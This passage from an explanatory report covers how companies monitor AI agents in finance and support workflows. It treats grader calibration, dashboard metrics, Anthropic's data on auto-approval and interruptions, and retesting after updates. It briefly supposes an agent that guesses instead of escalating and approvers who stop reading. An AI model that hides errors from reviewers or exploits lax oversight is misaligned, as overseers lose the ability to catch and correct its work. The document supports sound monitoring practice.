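A doubling of the agent's errors and an update that makes the grader slightly stricter produce the same figure. To tell them apart, the company needs payments that both the grader and experts have judged. As *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains, such a calibration set provides estimates of the grader's two rates. The company can then solve the formula for the true error rate:

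e = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same relationship to adjust the alarm threshold. If the company wants to act when 5% of payments are wrong, it should set the threshold for this grader's flagged share at 0.03 + (0.80 − 0.03) × 0.05, or about 6.9%. The threshold must also account for the uncertainty in the two rates.

A random calibration set of 400 payments contains only about 10 wrong ones. If the grader catches 8 of them, the 95% interval for s, the share of wrong payments it catches, runs from 44% to 97%. The company can narrow this interval by adding known errors from earlier months. Wrong payments are then overrepresented, so the company must reweight the combined sample before using it to estimate the overall error rate.

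*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns that experts' mistakes also distort the calibration. If experts wrongly label 1% of the correct payments as errors, the 400 payments contain about 10 real errors and 4 mislabeled payments. A grader that catches 80% of the real errors and usually passes the mislabeled payments would then seem to catch only about 58% of errors. Such mistakes occur in practice. In the live content-quality system that *PinSieve* (2026) describes, spot checks found that 7.8% of a sample of AI-written rationales were unfaithful, but 44% of these cases appeared to be annotation noise.

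A check that can't be completed should not count as a pass. *CARE* (2026), a study of customer-service agents, classifies inconclusive cases as neither good nor bad, but includes them in the total when it calculates the defect rate. This gives a lower bound on the defect rate, provided that the confirmed bad cases really are bad. If 10 of the invented company's 400 checks find an error and another 20 can't be completed because documents are missing, the sample's error rate could be anywhere from 2.5% to 7.5%.

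### What dashboard figures can mean

Companies usually have figures on approvals and delays long before they have a random sample, but the same change in those figures can be a good or a bad sign.

| Change | Good cause | Bad cause | How to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate rises | The agent makes fewer errors | Approvers have stopped reading | Planted errors |
| Override rate (share of proposals that approvers change) rises | Approvers catch more errors | The agent has got worse, or approvers spoil correct work | Expert check of a sample of overrides |
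| Escalation rate falls | The agent asks fewer needless questions | The agent guesses more often | Random sample of unreviewed work |
| Rework rate (share of finished cases that someone has to redo) falls | More cases are right the first time | Staff have stopped looking for errors | Random sample of finished work |
| Queue time (how long cases wait for an approver) falls | Cases are clearer or more staff are available | Approvers rush | Detection rate and decision time |

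*Jev-LiteMAS* (2026), which describes software that screens the work of AI agents, splits the escalation rate into its causes:

escalation rate = e × r + (1 − e) × n

Here e is the share of the work that is wrong, r the share of wrong work that goes to review, and n the share of right work that goes to review. At the invented company, 400 of the 600 wrong invoices and 1,600 of the 9,400 right ones go to the approver, so the escalation rate is 20%. Suppose the rate falls to 15%. If the approver now sees 400 wrong and 1,100 right invoices, the company does 500 fewer reviews without missing any more wrong invoices. If the approver instead sees 300 wrong and 1,200 right ones, the rate is also 15%, but the number of wrong invoices that nobody reviews has risen from 200 to 300.

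Overrides are more informative if the approver records what kind of change they made. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) separates changes that keep the agent's decision from those that replace it. If approvers often reword the agent's notes to suppliers but keep its decisions, the company may need a better template. If they often choose a different supplier, the agent may lack information or its policy may be ambiguous.

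### Automatic approval and interruptions

The largest published study of how people supervise an agent shows how hard such figures are to interpret. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covers millions of interactions with its models, partly through Claude Code. New users of Claude Code, with fewer than 50 sessions, let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They did so in around 9% of turns, the stretches of work between user messages, compared with 5% among users with about 10 sessions.

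Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop approving every action and instead watch the agent and step in when needed. That would explain why both automatic approvals and interruptions increase with experience, but there are other possible explanations. Someone who has switched off approval prompts can stop an action only by interrupting the agent. Anthropic also mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, and that the product's default settings make new users more likely to approve actions manually. People who reach 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start.

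Users also interrupt for mixed reasons. In 32% of interruptions, they wanted to supply missing technical information or a correction, but in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The study doesn't report how many harmful actions users stopped or missed. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely monitored agents in real time and often relied on reviewing the finished work, which gives some reason to doubt that experienced users watch closely.

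Among Anthropic's staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Interventions per session and interruptions per turn can move in opposite directions, so dashboards should be labeled with the measure they show.

Most of these findings concern programming, where people can run the code to see whether it works. Software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls in the wider data, and finance made up no more than a few percent. Anthropic notes that verifying an agent's work in finance may take considerable effort, so the shift towards monitoring could be slower there. An accounts clerk who lets an agent pay invoices automatically may see nothing on the screen that would prompt them to interrupt it.

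### How companies evaluate live workflows

Zafin, which sells software to banks, evaluated its own platform for managing AI agents. *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (Daya, Dunlap and colleagues, 2026) reports on 49 requests for changes to two Zafin products. The agents worked with restricted permissions, and people could review the request, the plan and the result.

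| Measure | Pricing software | Deal-negotiation software | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change requests | 30 | 19 | 49 |
| Estimated effort saved, average | 38% | 76% | 53% |
| Human interventions per request, average | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Work cycles per request, average | 6.7 | 9.4 | 7.8 |
| Work cycles per request, median | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The developers estimated how long the same work would have taken without the agents, and their team leaders checked the estimates. Both knew that their employer sells the platform, so the estimates may have favored it, even unintentionally. There was no control group, and both the platform and the products changed during the study. Daya and colleagues acknowledge that the results are descriptive and that they didn't measure quality. A request that saved 76% of the effort could therefore have caused defects that took more time to fix than it saved.

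Daya and colleagues also suggest that the number of cycles in the negotiation software may be high because the platform took over work from people. But the median is lower than in the pricing software, so a few very long requests probably raised the average. They say that privacy, access and audit controls stayed in place. They don't report how often reviewers caught an error or whether an outsider could reconstruct a decision from the logs, so we can't tell from the study whether the controls worked.

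Peer-reviewed evidence from live deployments is still scarce. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Rossell and colleagues, 2026), a KDD conference paper, reports results from A/B tests at the company Nubank, in which randomly chosen customers received different versions of a service. In support about card deliveries, the AI's net promoter score, which measures customers' willingness to recommend a service, improved by 37 percentage points. On most kinds of request, satisfaction with the AI was within a few points of satisfaction with expert staff. Because these tests assigned customers at random, as the Alibaba experiment did, they provide much stronger evidence than Zafin's estimates. However, Nubank's own staff ran the tests, and a satisfied customer may still have received a wrong answer.

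The micro1 study is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, but it has the most careful measurement of quality over time. It can't show that monitoring caused the improvement, because micro1 monitored the whole service and had no comparison group. Zhang and Esposito instead calculate how much monitoring would have to achieve to pay for itself. The reviewers cost $7,806 a month, and in September there were 428 fewer interview tickets than the earlier ratio would have predicted. If each ticket costs $100, monitoring pays for itself if it caused at least 18% of that reduction. The result depends heavily on which months are compared. With June instead of May as the starting point, the reduction would be near 1,900 tickets, and the required share would be about 4%. If the reduction is averaged over June to September instead of taken from September alone, it is much smaller, so the required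 share would be higher.

Monitoring has no value if the company would do the same thing whatever the results. micro1 received new results every two weeks but changed the live agent only three times in five months. A company should therefore record what it did about each alarm and how long that took.

### When to test again

Some changes make earlier results unreliable immediately, so the company shouldn't wait for the monthly sample to reveal a problem.

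| Change | What may no longer hold | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Model, instructions, tools or surrounding software | Accuracy, and how well the confidence scores sort the errors | Old and new versions on the same cases, then the qualification test again |
| Company policy | The answer key | New labels for the affected cases, then the same comparison |
| Case mix | The overall error rate and the review threshold | Results by type of case, weighted by the new volumes, and fresh cases of any new type |
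| Approvers, their screen or their workload | The detection rate | Planted errors |
| AI grader or its instructions | The trend in the error rate | Old and new graders on the same expert-labelled cases |

Jarmak recommends keeping the old version in working order, because a stored score from last year isn't enough for a fair comparison. If the old version now fails cases it used to pass, the test environment has probably changed. The company should also write down the rule for accepting a new version before it sees any results.

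Running both versions on the same invoices makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose the invented company tests an update on 400 invoices. The new version gets 12 wrong that the old one got right, and corrects 4 of the old one's errors. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time. That is weak evidence that the update is worse, but enough reason to look at the 12 new errors and run more cases before switching.

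A change in the case mix is easy to overlook because nobody has changed the software. At the invented company, the agent gets 97% of invoices with a purchase order right, but only 85% of the others. If the share of invoices with a purchase order falls from 75% to 60%, the agent's error rate before review rises from 6% to 7.8%. The company can detect the change in mix by tracking the volume of each type of invoice.

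Other changes never appear in the company's records, such as when a supplier updates a model without changing its name. To detect them, the company needs to rerun a fixed set of cases on a schedule, even when it believes nothing has changed.
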